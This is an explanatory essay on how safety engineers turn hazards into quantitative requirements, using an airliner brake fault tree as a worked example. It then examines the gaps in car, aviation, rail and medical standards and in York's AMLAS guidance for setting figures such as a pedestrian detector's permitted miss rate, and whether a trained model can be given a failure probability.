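# Hazard analysis and quantitative safety requirements for AI components: the methods and their gaps

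## From hazard to requirement in conventional safety engineering, and what a trained model changes

Safety engineering keeps the harm from machines such as aircraft, trains, cars and reactors to a level that society will accept. It begins with hazard analysis, in which engineers list the ways a system could hurt someone and judge how bad each would be. They then derive safety requirements from that list. Many of these are quantitative, such as a limit on how often an airliner may lose its brakes. Designers divide that limit among the parts, so that the maker of a valve or pump knows how often that part may fail.

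The approach has a good record. The US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) cites an airline-industry figure for fatality risk in 2022 of 0.11 per million jet flights. At that rate, a person who flew every day would go about 25,000 years on average before a fatal accident.

Engineers now want to put trained models into such systems. A model here is a mapping from inputs to outputs that a computer has learned from examples, whereas older software follows rules a programmer wrote. A typical model takes a camera image and reports the pedestrians in it. A trained component is the part of the system that contains one or more models, together with their pre-processing, post-processing and hardware. Engineers do not yet have a generally accepted procedure for turning a hazard into a numerical requirement for a trained component, such as the largest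 share of pedestrians it may miss. The reasons are easier to see if we first follow the conventional procedure on a system where it works.

A hazard is a system state or behaviour that can lead to harm in some circumstances. An aircraft without brakes is a hazard, but harm follows only if it is also running out of runway. Risk combines how often harm occurs with how severe it is. The acceptable-risk target is the highest rate of harm, or of a dangerous event, that the people responsible will tolerate for the whole system. The National Academies committee stresses that this level is a social judgement and depends on context. For example, the tolerable risk for the same aircraft differs between commercial and military use, and the Wright brothers accepted risks that nobody would accept from an airline.

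### Braking an airliner

*AIR6110 Contiguous Aircraft/System Development Process Example*, a teaching document from the standards body SAE International, follows the design of the wheel brakes for an imaginary airliner, the S18, which carries 300 to 350 passengers on flights of about five hours. Boeing and the Italian research institute Fondazione Bruno Kessler later jointly rebuilt the example as a formal model. The paper on this work, *Contract-based design and safety analysis of an aircraft wheel brake system* (Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues, 2015), gives the layout, the requirements and a failure probability for every part.

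The S18 brakes the eight wheels of its two main landing gears. Normally a "green" hydraulic pump supplies the pressure. In this normal mode, a computer called the braking system control unit reads the pedals and the wheel speeds and operates a valve for each wheel. If the green circuit loses pressure, a selector valve switches to a "blue" circuit, which the pedals work mechanically. If the blue pump fails as well, an accumulator (a tank of pressurized fluid) holds enough to stop the aircraft.

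The hazard is the loss of all wheel braking during landing or a rejected takeoff. Aviation practice classifies hazards by severity as catastrophic, hazardous, major or minor, and sets a maximum probability for each class. Loss of all braking is classed as hazardous, so it must be "extremely remote", with an average probability of about 10⁻⁷ per flight hour or less. If the brakes on all wheels come on by themselves once the aircraft is too fast to abandon its takeoff, the hazard is catastrophic. It must therefore be "extremely improbable", at 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less. In addition, no single failure may cause a catastrophic hazard, however unlikely that failure is.

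Engineers next draw a fault tree, a diagram used to calculate the probability of a dangerous event from the probabilities of its causes. If any one of several faults is enough to cause the event, its probability is very nearly the sum of theirs when they are small. For example, the green circuit stops working if its shutoff valve, the selector valve or a meter valve fails. Bozzano and colleagues assign these failures probabilities of 1.0 × 10⁻⁵, 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ and 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, which gives 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ for the circuit. If several faults must coincide, their probabilities multiply, provided the faults are independent. All braking is lost if the selector valve sticks in the position that shuts out the blue circuit (1.0 × 10⁻⁵) and the green pump also fails (3.0 × 10⁻⁵), a combination with a probability of 3.0 × 10⁻¹⁰.

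A computer can search for every such combination. *Formal Design and Safety Analysis of AIR6110 Wheel Brake System* (Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues, 2015), the conference paper on the same project, reports a total of 4.51 × 10⁻¹⁰ for the final design. No single fault removes all braking, but six pairs of faults and 627 combinations of three do. The total is a lower bound because the search for the largest combinations ran out of time.

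Comparing that total with the limit of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour also requires the exposure time, which is the period over which the fault could have occurred. PTC's *SAE Fault Tree Calculations*, a software vendor's guide, lists flight duration and the interval between maintenance checks among the factors that determine exposure time. For example, a valve that can fail silently and that mechanics inspect every few hundred hours has an exposure time of a few hundred hours.

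Engineers also apply the same arithmetic from the top down to set a requirement for each part. A risk budget is the share of the acceptable-risk target that they give to one hazard or one component. In SAE's example, a control unit fails with a probability of 2.17 × 10⁻⁴. Bozzano and colleagues needed figures for the 25 parts inside it, so they set aside 8 × 10⁻⁷ for the part that monitors the others and split the rest equally among the remaining 24. Each of those parts gets about 9 × 10⁻⁶, which is a share of the total rather than a measured failure probability.

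On its own, the control unit falls short of 10⁻⁷ by a factor of about two thousand, which is normal. The system reaches its target because its parts back one another up. The first version of the S18 brakes had one hydraulic circuit and one control unit, and a preliminary safety assessment led the designers to add a second of each.

These calculations assume that failures are independent. If two control units each fail with probability 2.17 × 10⁻⁴, independently of each other, the probability of losing both is the square of that, or about 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. If a single condition, such as a fire in the equipment bay, disables both at once, the probability of losing both is instead the probability of the fire. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. A later version of the S18 design merged the two control units into one unit with two channels, which was cheaper and easier to maintain. Bozzano and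 colleagues obtained identical fault trees for the two versions, but cautioned that the merged unit could violate the independence assumption in very rare situations. Engineers have to check for those situations in a separate analysis.

### Why hardware gets a number and software gets a level

The numbers in a fault tree usually describe random hardware failure. For example, nobody can predict when a particular pump will wear out, but a large fleet of pumps fails at a fairly steady rate, which the maker can estimate from tests and service records.

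A systematic failure, by contrast, comes from a mistake in the specification, design or code. Every copy of the product contains the mistake, and it causes a failure whenever the triggering conditions recur. An early layout of the S18 brakes had such a mistake. It put the accumulator downstream of the selector valve, where an accumulator fault could apply the brakes without a command. SAE's document reports the problem for the third version of the design, and Bozzano and colleagues found that the second already had it. Better accumulators would have made the event rarer, but every aircraft built to that design would still have had the flaw.

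Software does not wear out, so all its failures are systematic. How often a bug causes a failure depends on how often the inputs that trigger it occur, and engineers who know those inputs will normally remove the bug instead of estimating its frequency. Safety standards therefore mostly assign software an integrity level instead of a failure rate. The level sets how rigorously a function must be developed. General industry uses safety integrity levels (SIL) 1 to 4, the car industry uses automotive safety integrity levels (ASIL) A to D, and aviation uses design assurance levels (DAL), of which A is the strictest. The National Academies suggest SIL 1 for the traffic lights at a junction and SIL 4 for the flight controls of a fly-by-wire aircraft.

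*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from the French aerospace, rail and car industries, describes the same division in the main car standard. The standard considers systematic failures of both hardware and software, but random failures of hardware only. For software, it requires managed and traceable requirements, broken down level by level, with tests at each level. The S18's control unit could in principle brake every wheel during takeoff, which is the catastrophic case, so its software would ordinarily have to meet level A. The fault tree would include a number for the electronics but only the assigned level for the code.

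Relying on rigour to prevent failures is reasonable as long as there is a written specification, because a reviewer can then find the code that implements each requirement and the test that checks it. However, nobody can say exactly how many failures a given amount of rigour prevents.

### Failures per hour and failures per demand

The pump runs for the whole flight, so its natural unit is failures per hour. The brakes matter when the pilot needs them, so for them the natural unit is the probability of failure per demand. The conversion is simple:

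failures per hour = demands per hour × probability of failure per demand

The S18 lands once every five hours, which places 0.2 demands per hour on its brakes. Counting landings only, a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour then allows a failure probability of 5 × 10⁻⁷ per landing. If the same aircraft flew one-hour flights, the allowance would drop to 10⁻⁷ per landing with no change to the brakes, so a requirement per demand always contains an assumption about how often the system is used.

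Detector performance is measured in the second unit. Recall is the share of real objects that a detector reports, and the miss rate is the share it fails to report, so a recall of 99 percent is a miss rate of one in a hundred. Whether that is tolerable depends on how often the car meets a pedestrian in its path. To take invented figures, a car that meets one every ten hours would miss one per thousand hours of driving, and a car that meets one every hundred hours would miss one per ten thousand hours.

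Engineers therefore have to describe how the system will be used as carefully as they describe the system itself. The operating domain, often called the operational design domain or ODD, is the set of conditions in which the system is designed to work, for instance motorways by day in dry weather. The operational profile is how often each kind of input occurs in real use, and it can be quite different for two cars with the same operating domain.

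### A method already in dispute

The step from a hazard to a quantitative requirement for one component was contested well before anyone proposed using a trained model as that component. Lindsay, McDermid and Tombs (2000), in *Deriving Quantified Safety Requirements in Complex Systems*, a paper for the computer-safety conference SAFECOMP, complained that in practice there was confusion over whether hazard-analysis techniques were being used to assess risk or to assign targets. The S18 figures show how easily the two are confused. The 9 × 10⁻⁶ for each part of the control unit began as a share of a total, and was then entered in a fault tree as if it were a property of the part. Lindsay and colleagues wanted to combine the existing techniques into one process for setting both functional requirements and maximum acceptable failure rates for logically complex components, including software.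 Whether software can have a failure rate in any useful sense was disputed then and still is.

Another criticism is that the method focuses on failures of individual parts. *A Comparison of SAE ARP 4761 and STPA Safety Assessment Processes* applies the standard aviation process (ARP 4761) and a newer hazard-analysis technique (STPA) to a wheel-brake example. It argues that problems in software-intensive aircraft increasingly come from bad interactions between functions and from flawed requirements, which have become much harder to recognise. Accurate failure rates in a fault tree are little help if every part meets its requirement but the requirement is wrong.

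### Two engineering cultures

Machine learning developed outside safety engineering, and the first finding of the National Academies report is that the two communities have different methods, standards and cultures that someone has to reconcile. Frueh (2025), in *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*, quotes two committee members on the practical differences. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist, contrasts the average-case accuracy that machine-learning researchers usually pursue with the worst-case accuracy that concerns safety engineers. George Pappas, the chair, points to the design habits behind this contrast: safety engineers restrict the domain until the system performs well enough, while machine-learning researchers try to build a model that works everywhere.

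The committee illustrates the gap with two figures that are not directly comparable. The best image classifier it cites correctly labels 97.0 percent of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard research benchmark, whereas a common baseline for a safety-critical system is an error rate of 10⁻⁹. The classifier's 3 percent error rate is a share of pictures, but the report's summary gives no unit for the 10⁻⁹. In aviation it would be per flight hour, while Frueh describes it as being free of error 99.9999999 percent of the time, which is a third measure. An average over ImageNet's many categories is also weak evidence of how well a classifier recognizes pedestrians on a road.

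The National Academies conclude that machine learning alone cannot close the gap, and that designers will have to combine trained components with fault detection and other sensors, such as radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light). This seems right, but the size of the gap is the weaker argument for it. The S18's control unit also fell far short of its system's target, and redundancy made up the difference. Four properties of trained models make it hard to do the same for a detector by entering its miss rate in the fault tree, adding a second sensor and multiplying the two miss rates.

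1. The task has no complete specification. Nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels are a pedestrian, so a set of training examples stands in for the specification, and as the National Academies point out, no such set can cover every combination of inputs.

2. The component errs without being faulty. A detector can overlook a pedestrian with no bug in its code and no broken chip, a kind of error called a performance insufficiency, and neither a hardware failure rate nor an integrity level was designed to deal with it.

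3. The error rate depends on what the component meets. Training tends to lower the average error by accepting more mistakes on rare cases, so the rate climbs when those cases become common, as the National Academies describe for medical-imaging systems that move from a university hospital to one with a different mix of patients.

4. The errors cluster. A detector that misses a pedestrian in fog will probably miss the same pedestrian in the next image, and a second model with similar training may well miss that pedestrian too, in which case multiplying the two miss rates gives a figure that is far too low.

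## What the standards ask for and where their instructions stop

None of the main safety standards gives every step for getting from a hazard to a numerical requirement for an AI component, such as the permitted miss rate of a pedestrian detector. Several stop at an integrity level or a target for the whole system, and those written for trained models start from a requirement that someone has already worked out.

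| Document | What it gives an engineer | How far it leads towards a figure for a trained component |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (cars, 2018) | An ASIL for each safety requirement, and failure-rate targets for electronics | Stops at the ASIL |
| ISO 21448 (cars, 2022) | Risk criteria for the vehicle, and scenarios to test | Suggests dividing the vehicle's target, with little on how |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (cars, 2024) | A development process for AI in vehicles | Starts after the division |
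| ISO/IEC TR 5469 (all industries, 2024) | Classes of AI technology and of its uses, with methods for reducing risk | Compares risks in words only |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 (all industries, draft) | Requirements, guidance and examples for AI in safety functions | Needs another safety standard beside it |
| DO-178C (aircraft software, 2011) | Up to 71 objectives, depending on the level | Stops at the level |
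| EASA concept paper (aircraft, second issue 2024) | Objectives for trained models, including performance metrics | Leaves the derivation to the applicant |
| ED-324/ARP6983 (aircraft, draft) | A development process for trained models | Takes the requirement from the aircraft's safety assessment |
| EN 50126, 50128 and 50129 (rail) | A tolerable rate for each hazard, divided among functions | Reaches the function, then gives its software a SIL |
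| ISO 14971 (medical devices, 2019) | A risk-management process | Leaves the acceptable risk to the manufacturer |

### Cars: from a grade to a target

Under ISO 26262, the main standard for electronics and software in cars, engineers grade each hazard by rating the severity of the possible injury from 1 to 3, the exposure (how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters) from 1 to 4, and the controllability (how hard it would be for the driver to prevent the harm) from 1 to 3. The highest rating on all three gives the strictest grade, ASIL D. Each step down on any of them lowers the grade by one, through C, B and A to "QM", which means ordinary quality management is enough. The standard's numerical targets, such as 10⁻⁸ per hour at ASIL D, cover only random hardware failures.

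*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes two limits of ISO 26262 that matter for an AI detector. The standard assumes the intended function is safe and covers only deviations from it. If the specification doesn't say that the car should slow for potholes, hitting one at full speed is not a malfunction. The standard also calls for developers to fix every error they find. The paper gives the example of a car that must detect pedestrians within 50 metres and place them to within one metre along the road. No current perception system does this every time, and enough testing will always reveal another violation, so a developer who had to remove every error would never finish.

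ISO 21448 addresses part of this problem by covering performance insufficiencies, including those in some components that ISO 26262 passes over. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm, 2026) shows the difference with a feature that steers the car on motorways while the driver's hands are off the wheel. In the example, the car is on an ordinary road beside a motorway, wrongly places itself on the motorway and offers to take over the steering. Under ISO 26262, the paper rates this hazard 2 for each of severity, exposure and controllability, which gives QM, meaning no ASIL. Under ISO 21448, any hazard with severity and controllability above zero requires an assessment of the remaining risk. A component with no ASIL may therefore still need a numerical requirement.

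### The hand-over between ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800

For cars at automation Level 3 and above, where the driver may stop watching the road, ISO 21448 suggests breaking the vehicle's acceptable-risk target down into performance requirements that engineers can verify on each component. Werling and colleagues write that the standard "stays vague on how to accomplish that". They regard two statistical methods as essential for this, though the standard only mentions them: simulating the car in a large number of randomly drawn situations, and calculating which uncertain inputs affect the result most.

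ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adapts the two older standards to AI but does not supply the missing step. Werling and colleagues found that it assumes engineers have already used ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to obtain an error rate or similar figure for the AI component. Engineers who need to know how to derive that figure are therefore sent back to ISO 21448, where the step is missing.

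Werling and colleagues have an interest in finding a gap in the standards, because their paper presents the method BMW developed for its own Level 3 car. But ISO's introduction to the document supports their starting point. It puts hazard analysis and risk analysis outside the scope and refers readers to ISO 26262, ISO 21448 or more specific standards, such as ISO/TS 5083 on automated driving. The introduction also says the document offers "a method for deriving AI safety requirements", and there are sections on quantitative targets and on the design of metrics and thresholds. However, the method's inputs, as Abbaspour and colleagues list them, include the safety requirements already allocated to the AI system. The method therefore refines existing requirements, whereas Werling and colleagues want to know how to produce them.

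Abbaspour and colleagues take a more favourable view of the standards. On their account, engineers break the vehicle's acceptance criteria down into targets for classes of scenario and give each AI requirement a metric. They then measure that metric, estimate the resulting risk and tighten the requirement until the risk is low enough. In the worked example, the module that decides whether the car is on a suitable motorway must be right at least 99 percent of the time, with no more than one false classification in ten hours of continuous operation. The example target for the vehicle is at most 10⁻⁶ undesired events per kilometre.

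These numbers do not follow from one another. At 100 km/h, ten hours of driving is 1,000 kilometres, so the module may make one error every 1,000 kilometres, a thousand times the rate set as the vehicle's target. The vehicle could still meet its target if no more than one in a thousand of these errors led to an undesired event, but the paper does not estimate that share. The module's two limits do not match either. It has to produce a confidence score at least five times a second, or 180,000 times in ten hours. If each score counts as a classification, the 99 percent requirement allows 1,800 errors in that time, while the other requirement allows one. Abbaspour and colleagues call the example a proof of concept, so it would be unfair to hold them to the figures, but it shows that an engineer can follow the recommended steps and still be free to choose almost any number.

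Some of the disagreement comes from the car's level of automation. The Qualcomm example is a Level 2 system, in which the driver remains responsible. Werling and colleagues agree that the existing standards work at that level. For a lane-keeping assistant with a hard limit on its steering force, they suggest a target such as one failure per 1,000 hours, which a manufacturer can check by driving the complete car, without dividing the target among components. At Level 3, manufacturers can no longer rely on the driver to catch the failure, the target becomes much stricter, and testing the complete car would take a substantial fleet many years. The hand-over gap therefore exists at Level 3, where manufacturers most need a figure for each component.

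### Aircraft, trains and medical devices

DO-178C, the aviation software standard, takes an assurance level from the aircraft's safety assessment and sets objectives for that level, 71 of them at level A. It warns against using a level as a failure rate. Many of the objectives concern the links between requirements, code and tests. These objectives fit a trained model badly, because tests can exercise every line of its code without showing that it recognizes a runway.

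The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) concept paper on trained models requires applicants to define performance metrics for the model, include its performance in the safety assessment, and give quantified limits on how much worse it could do in service than in testing. The paper is more explicit about numbers than DO-178C, but applicants must still work out which metric, and what value of it, satisfies a limit such as 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. ED-324/ARP6983, which the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE have been drafting, is a process standard like DO-178C. It is intended to work alongside the existing method of aircraft safety assessment, so the quantitative requirement would still have to come from that assessment.

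Rail has the most complete procedure. Under EN 50126, engineers set a tolerable rate for each hazard and divide it among the functions whose failure could cause the hazard. Each function's rate determines its SIL. A SIL 4 function, for instance, must fail dangerously less than once in 10⁸ hours. Engineers can derive a rate for a function such as "detect an obstacle on the track". For the software, EN 50128 and its successor, EN 50716, prescribe development measures according to the SIL. They give no method for applying the rate to the software, so engineers working on driverless trains have had to decide for themselves what it means for a detector.

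ISO 14971, which covers medical devices from thermometers to radiotherapy machines, requires manufacturers to set criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify any levels. If a manufacturer cannot estimate the probability of a harm, it must list the possible consequences and work from those. This is often the case for software failures, and a manufacturer of a diagnostic model can follow the standard without ever deriving a permitted miss rate.

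### Standards for all industries

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), or TR 5469, is a technical report for developers in any industry who want to use AI in a safety function. It notes that mature functional safety standards do not cover AI, and that some explicitly forbid it. TR 5469 sorts AI by the type of technology and by the job it does in the system. For the most conventional technologies, engineers can apply the existing standards. For the rest, they choose the properties the system must have, case by case, then derive acceptance criteria for them. The report compares the risk of different combinations of technology and job, but only qualitatively.

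A technical specification, TS 22440, is to follow it, with one part each for requirements, guidance and examples. BSI, the British standards body, says the project is needed because existing cross-industry standards do not fully cover AI, which makes the technology hard for companies to adopt. The examples, in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, had reached committee draft by 2026, and the comment period closed on 11 April. They could be the most useful part for an engineer looking for a number. According to DIN, the German standards body, the requirements in Part 1 are meant to be used with the applicable functional safety standards. If so, TS 22440 will probably share any gaps in those standards' guidance on dividing a target.

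### The York guidance: SACE and AMLAS

The University of York's free guidance covers more of the process than any of these standards. It has two linked methods, Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE) for the whole system and Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems (AMLAS) for the trained component.

*Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Shahbeigi and Hawkins, 2025) goes through the eight stages of SACE. Engineers describe the conditions in which the system will operate, identify hazardous scenarios, and define a safe way of operating, including the system's safety requirements. In the fourth stage, they break those requirements down through the levels of the design and justify each step. The justification has to explain why the lower-level requirements are sufficient, because a link between two database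 entries is little evidence that they are. The remaining stages cover the design itself, hazardous failures, operation outside the intended conditions, and verification.

SACE leaves the detailed requirements for a trained component to AMLAS. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages, each with its own products:

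1. Scoping produces the safety requirements allocated to the component, in terms that do not depend on machine learning.
2. Requirements assurance turns these into requirements on the model's performance and robustness, and checks them.
3. Data management produces requirements for the data and three separate data sets, for development, internal testing and verification.
4. Model learning produces the trained model and the results of the developers' own tests.
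5. Model verification produces evidence that the model meets its safety requirements.
6. Deployment produces the integrated component and the results of testing it in the system.

Every stage also contributes a piece of the safety case, the structured argument that the system is safe enough for a particular use.

The number should appear in the second stage. Hawkins and colleagues begin with a car that, when it is 50 metres from a crossing, must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing in their correct position. They translate "correct position" into a requirement that the box the model draws around a person be at most 10 percent larger in any dimension than the smallest box that fits. They later give two example performance requirements, that the model place a feature within 5 pixels of its true position and that it identify any person in the defined area "with an accuracy of at least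 0.93".

The 0.93 is not derived from a hazard or a risk budget. If accuracy here means recall, the component may miss seven people in every hundred. Whether a car could tolerate that depends on its other sensors, how long it has to notice each person and how often people step out. The guidance tells engineers to take redundancy and human oversight into account when they allocate requirements, but it gives no calculation for doing so. Domain experts or regulations must supply the acceptable-risk targets. The guidance also assumes that the allocated requirements are correct, and leaves that assumption to be justified in the safety case for the whole system. That leads back to the fourth stage of SACE, so York's two documents also have a hand-over problem.

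AMLAS includes a way to check a proposed figure. Engineers can simulate the system in a set of operational scenarios, with a model that performs exactly as the requirement specifies. If a simulated car whose detector misses seven percent of people keeps hitting people, a required recall of 0.93 is too low. An engineer could try different values until the simulated accident rate fell below the target, but the result would be only as reliable as the simulator's assumptions about which people the detector misses.

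### What the York survey found missing

Shahbeigi and Hawkins reviewed the research on safety requirements for trained components to see whether anyone had filled these gaps. They found little work that derives such requirements systematically and traces them to the system's requirements. They also concluded that neither SACE nor AMLAS gives detailed guidance on how to structure a requirement for a model, how to judge it or how to show its link to the level above. This criticism is more convincing because Hawkins is the lead author of AMLAS.

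The survey covers six topics: specification, variability in operating conditions, traceability, data requirements, new kinds of requirement such as explainability, and safety metrics. It found weaknesses in the proposals for traceability, the topic closest to dividing a risk budget. One proposal combines six modelling techniques and connects their elements in a matrix, but does not explain why the connections hold. Another replaces low-level software requirements with the training data, the network's architecture and the learning settings, but according to the survey it needs more detail before anyone can assess it. Shahbeigi and Hawkins recommend adding an argument to each link to explain how the lower requirement satisfies the higher one. This would expose an unsupported figure, but somebody would still have to calculate a better one.

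The survey cites work showing that recall alone does not determine whether a component is safe. It also reports that the labels used as correct answers can be inconsistent. In one experiment, people who labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, agreed with their own earlier labels only 81 percent of the time. Labelling web pages is a different task from labelling pedestrians, but Hawkins and colleagues report a similar difficulty in medicine. When three retinal specialists settled their disagreements by discussion instead of by majority vote, the same model appeared to make 30 percent fewer errors. A requirement for a miss rate therefore has to specify how people will decide what counts as a miss.

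The survey gives no search method or count of papers, so its conclusion that little exists is an expert judgement. It also does not cover the arithmetic of dividing a risk target, even though Werling and colleagues found that step missing from the standards for cars.

### Why a standard might be right to leave the number out

In the introduction to ISO/PAS 8800, ISO argues that the uses of AI in vehicles vary so widely, and the technology changes so quickly, that it is "not possible to provide detailed requirements" that would guarantee an acceptably low risk. The document therefore helps each project build its own argument for safety. It has to cover both pedestrian detectors and engine controllers that use AI to improve performance, and a maximum miss rate would be meaningless for an engine controller.

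Requiring the same figure of every system could do harm, even if the requirement covered only pedestrian detectors. A miss rate that is tolerable on a motorway could be disastrous outside a school. If people in wheelchairs make up one percent of the test set, a detector can miss every one of them and still achieve 99 percent recall. Hawkins and colleagues warn that relying too much on a single measure tends to produce systems that meet their acceptance criteria but still behave in unintended ways. They also point out that errors of the same kind can differ greatly in effect. For example, a car that reads a 40 mph sign as 30 is a nuisance, while one that reads it as 70 is dangerous. Once a number is in a standard, manufacturers will design to it and courts may treat it as sufficient, whether or not it had a good basis.

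This is a strong reason not to print a miss rate in a standard, but a much weaker reason not to print a procedure for working one out. Aviation practice does not prescribe a failure rate for a selector valve either, but engineers can use a fault tree to work one out for their own aircraft, and the same procedure fits thousands of different parts. The likelier reason the standards lack such a procedure for trained components is that committees mostly write down methods engineers already agree on, and engineers have not yet agreed on one for these components.

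For cars, ISO lists ISO/PAS 8800 as due for revision, and on 7 October 2026 it registered two parts of a full international standard on the same subject. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will define the concepts. Part 2 will set general requirements for any AI technology and any application, and leave the detail for particular methods to later parts. ISO is also preparing a new edition of ISO 26262, whose vocabulary, *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1*, was still a working draft in March 2026. The project most likely to help with figures for components is *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*, a technical report ISO began in June 2026.

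## Can a trained model be given a failure probability?

ISO's planned report on metrics can help engineers set a figure for a trained component only if a failure probability is meaningful for such a component, and some engineers deny that it is. They would give the model an integrity level, like any other software. Others would treat it more like the pump in the S18's brakes and give it a failure probability, either alone or alongside an integrity level.

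### The case against a number

A model stops changing once training ends. If it misses a pedestrian in one image, it will miss that pedestrian every time it is given the identical image. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025, NASA Ames Research Center) therefore describes such a model as deterministic and its errors as systematic. Safety engineers describe software bugs the same way. A systematic error should be corrected rather than given a failure rate.

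Aviation has long followed this reasoning. Pai notes that its software guidance deliberately avoids failure probabilities. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, want the guidance to keep avoiding them. They would tell a mechanical engineer who asked for the reliability of a piece of software that it is either 1 or 0.

Daniels and Tudor mainly criticise the assumption that runs of a program form a Bernoulli process, a series of trials that, like coin tosses, all have the same chance of success. They describe a program that works 65,535 times, then fails on the next run because a counter overflows. Another program mishandles 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it runs for 35,040 hours without a failure, then fails on 29 February 2020. They also cite the Ariane 5 accident, in which software that had worked on the Ariane 4 rocket failed under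 slightly different conditions.

Daniels and Tudor also quote DO-178C's statement that methods for predicting software reliability "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". But that passage is about predictions from development data, such as the structure of the code or the rate at which testers found defects, not about counting how often a finished detector misses pedestrians. IEC 61508, the general industrial standard, differs from DO-178C and recommends probabilistic testing of software, most strongly at SIL 4.

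### Fixed answers, random inputs

The usual reply is that the model's answer to each image is fixed, but nobody knows which image will come next, so its failures still have a meaningful frequency. Similarly, how often a misprinted table misleads people depends on how often they look up a misprinted entry.

The nuclear industry has had the same argument about conventional software. *Development of Quantitative Software Reliability Models for Digital Protection Systems* (2013), a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, says an expert panel agreed that software failure is "basically a deterministic process", and that engineers use probability because they cannot account for all the variables behind it. The panel also agreed that software failure rates are meaningful and can go into a reliability model. Its reasoning is sound, although its members were specialists in software reliability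 and risk assessment and so were unlikely to conclude that failure rates are meaningless.

Pai turns the same idea into a definition for trained models. In slightly simplified notation:

P(failure) = Σ w(x) · p(x)

- x is one possible input, such as one camera image.
- Σ means that the sum runs over every input that can occur in the operating domain.
- w(x) is 1 if the model gives the wrong output for x, and 0 if it gives the right one.
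- p(x) is the probability that the next input in real use will be x. The values of p(x) for all inputs together make up the operational profile.

The failure probability is the summed probability of all the inputs the model gets wrong. Pai also proves that if a model gives yes-or-no answers and every mistake counts equally, this probability equals the generalization error, the machine-learning term for the expected error on new inputs. An error rate on a test set is therefore an estimate of a failure probability, provided the test set has the same mix of inputs as real use.

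Some engineers instead derive a failure probability by treating the model itself as random. Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that a model learned from a random sample makes partly random decisions, so its failures should count toward the limit on dangerous random failures. Delseny and colleagues likewise call machine-learning algorithms "fundamentally stochastic". This is not quite right for a model that has stopped learning, because the deployed model is fixed, even though a different sample would have produced a different one.

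Braband and Schäbe's worked example contains a better reason. A classifier sorts objects into "left" and "right" using a single measurement, and the two groups overlap. A measurement in the overlap always gets the same answer, but the answer is sometimes wrong because objects from both groups produce that measurement. Similarly, a few dark pixels in the distance of a camera image could be either a child or a litter bin. Such an input does not always give the same error, so w(x) becomes the share of occasions on which the answer is wrong.

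### A detector that fails in low sun

Suppose a detector misses every pedestrian when the sun is low and shining into the camera, and never misses one otherwise. If low sun makes up 0.1 percent of its use, the failure probability is

0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0 = 0.001

On an east–west commuter route where low sun makes up 5 percent of use, the same calculation gives a failure probability of 0.05, which is fifty times as high even though the model is unchanged. A car that meets a pedestrian in its path once every ten hours would miss one per 10,000 hours in the first case and one per 200 hours in the second.

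A failure probability therefore applies to a model under a particular operational profile, and a supplier's miss rate is incomplete without one. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, build the profile into their measure, the probability of misclassification per random input. They call reliability a "user-centred property" because it depends on what users do with the product. For a pedestrian detector, the profile should count pedestrian encounters rather than driving hours. If people mostly cross the road on their way home at sunset, sunset can account for a much larger share of encounters than of driving hours.

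An average also doesn't show when the failures happen. Garrett and Apostolakis (1999), in *Context in the Risk Assessment of Digital Systems*, argued that software fails when it meets a context it wasn't properly designed for, rather than at random. They called this an "error-forcing context". Low sun is such a context for this detector. Its failure probability is then 1, so anyone crossing the road at that moment is at risk, whatever the yearly average.

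The NRC report deals with this by giving each plant condition its own operational profile and estimating a separate failure probability for it. An engineer who did the same for the car would report a failure probability of 1 in low sun and 0 otherwise. These two figures are more useful than 0.001, because they show that switching the system off in low sun would reduce the failure probability to 0 without retraining.

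### How the counterexamples fare

Once the definition includes the profile, the leap-year program has a failure probability of 1 in 1,461, or about 0.0007, on a randomly chosen day. The four-year trial missed the fault because it left out the one day on which the program fails. Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, call this a "textbook mistake" in sampling and no reason to give up statistics. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, makes the related point that the examples do not meet the conditions for a Bernoulli process. They show that some programs are not Bernoulli processes, which leaves open whether a particular detector is one. Ariane 5 is a warning against assuming that a good record will hold under a new profile. Pai raises the same concern about a profile that drifts, since the miss rate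 is constant only while the mix of inputs is stable.

In one respect, it is easier to give a failure probability to a trained model than to the software Daniels and Tudor had in mind. A simple image-recognition network keeps no memory from one image to the next, so it has no counter that could overflow, although the code around it may have one.

Trained models are harder to assess in two other respects. Nobody can list all the conditions that might make an image detector fail, whereas programmers know that a calendar must handle 29 February. Random sampling from real use will include unlisted conditions in proportion to how often they occur, but only if engineers can sample the use their claim covers. They can't do this for a new product because it has no users yet.

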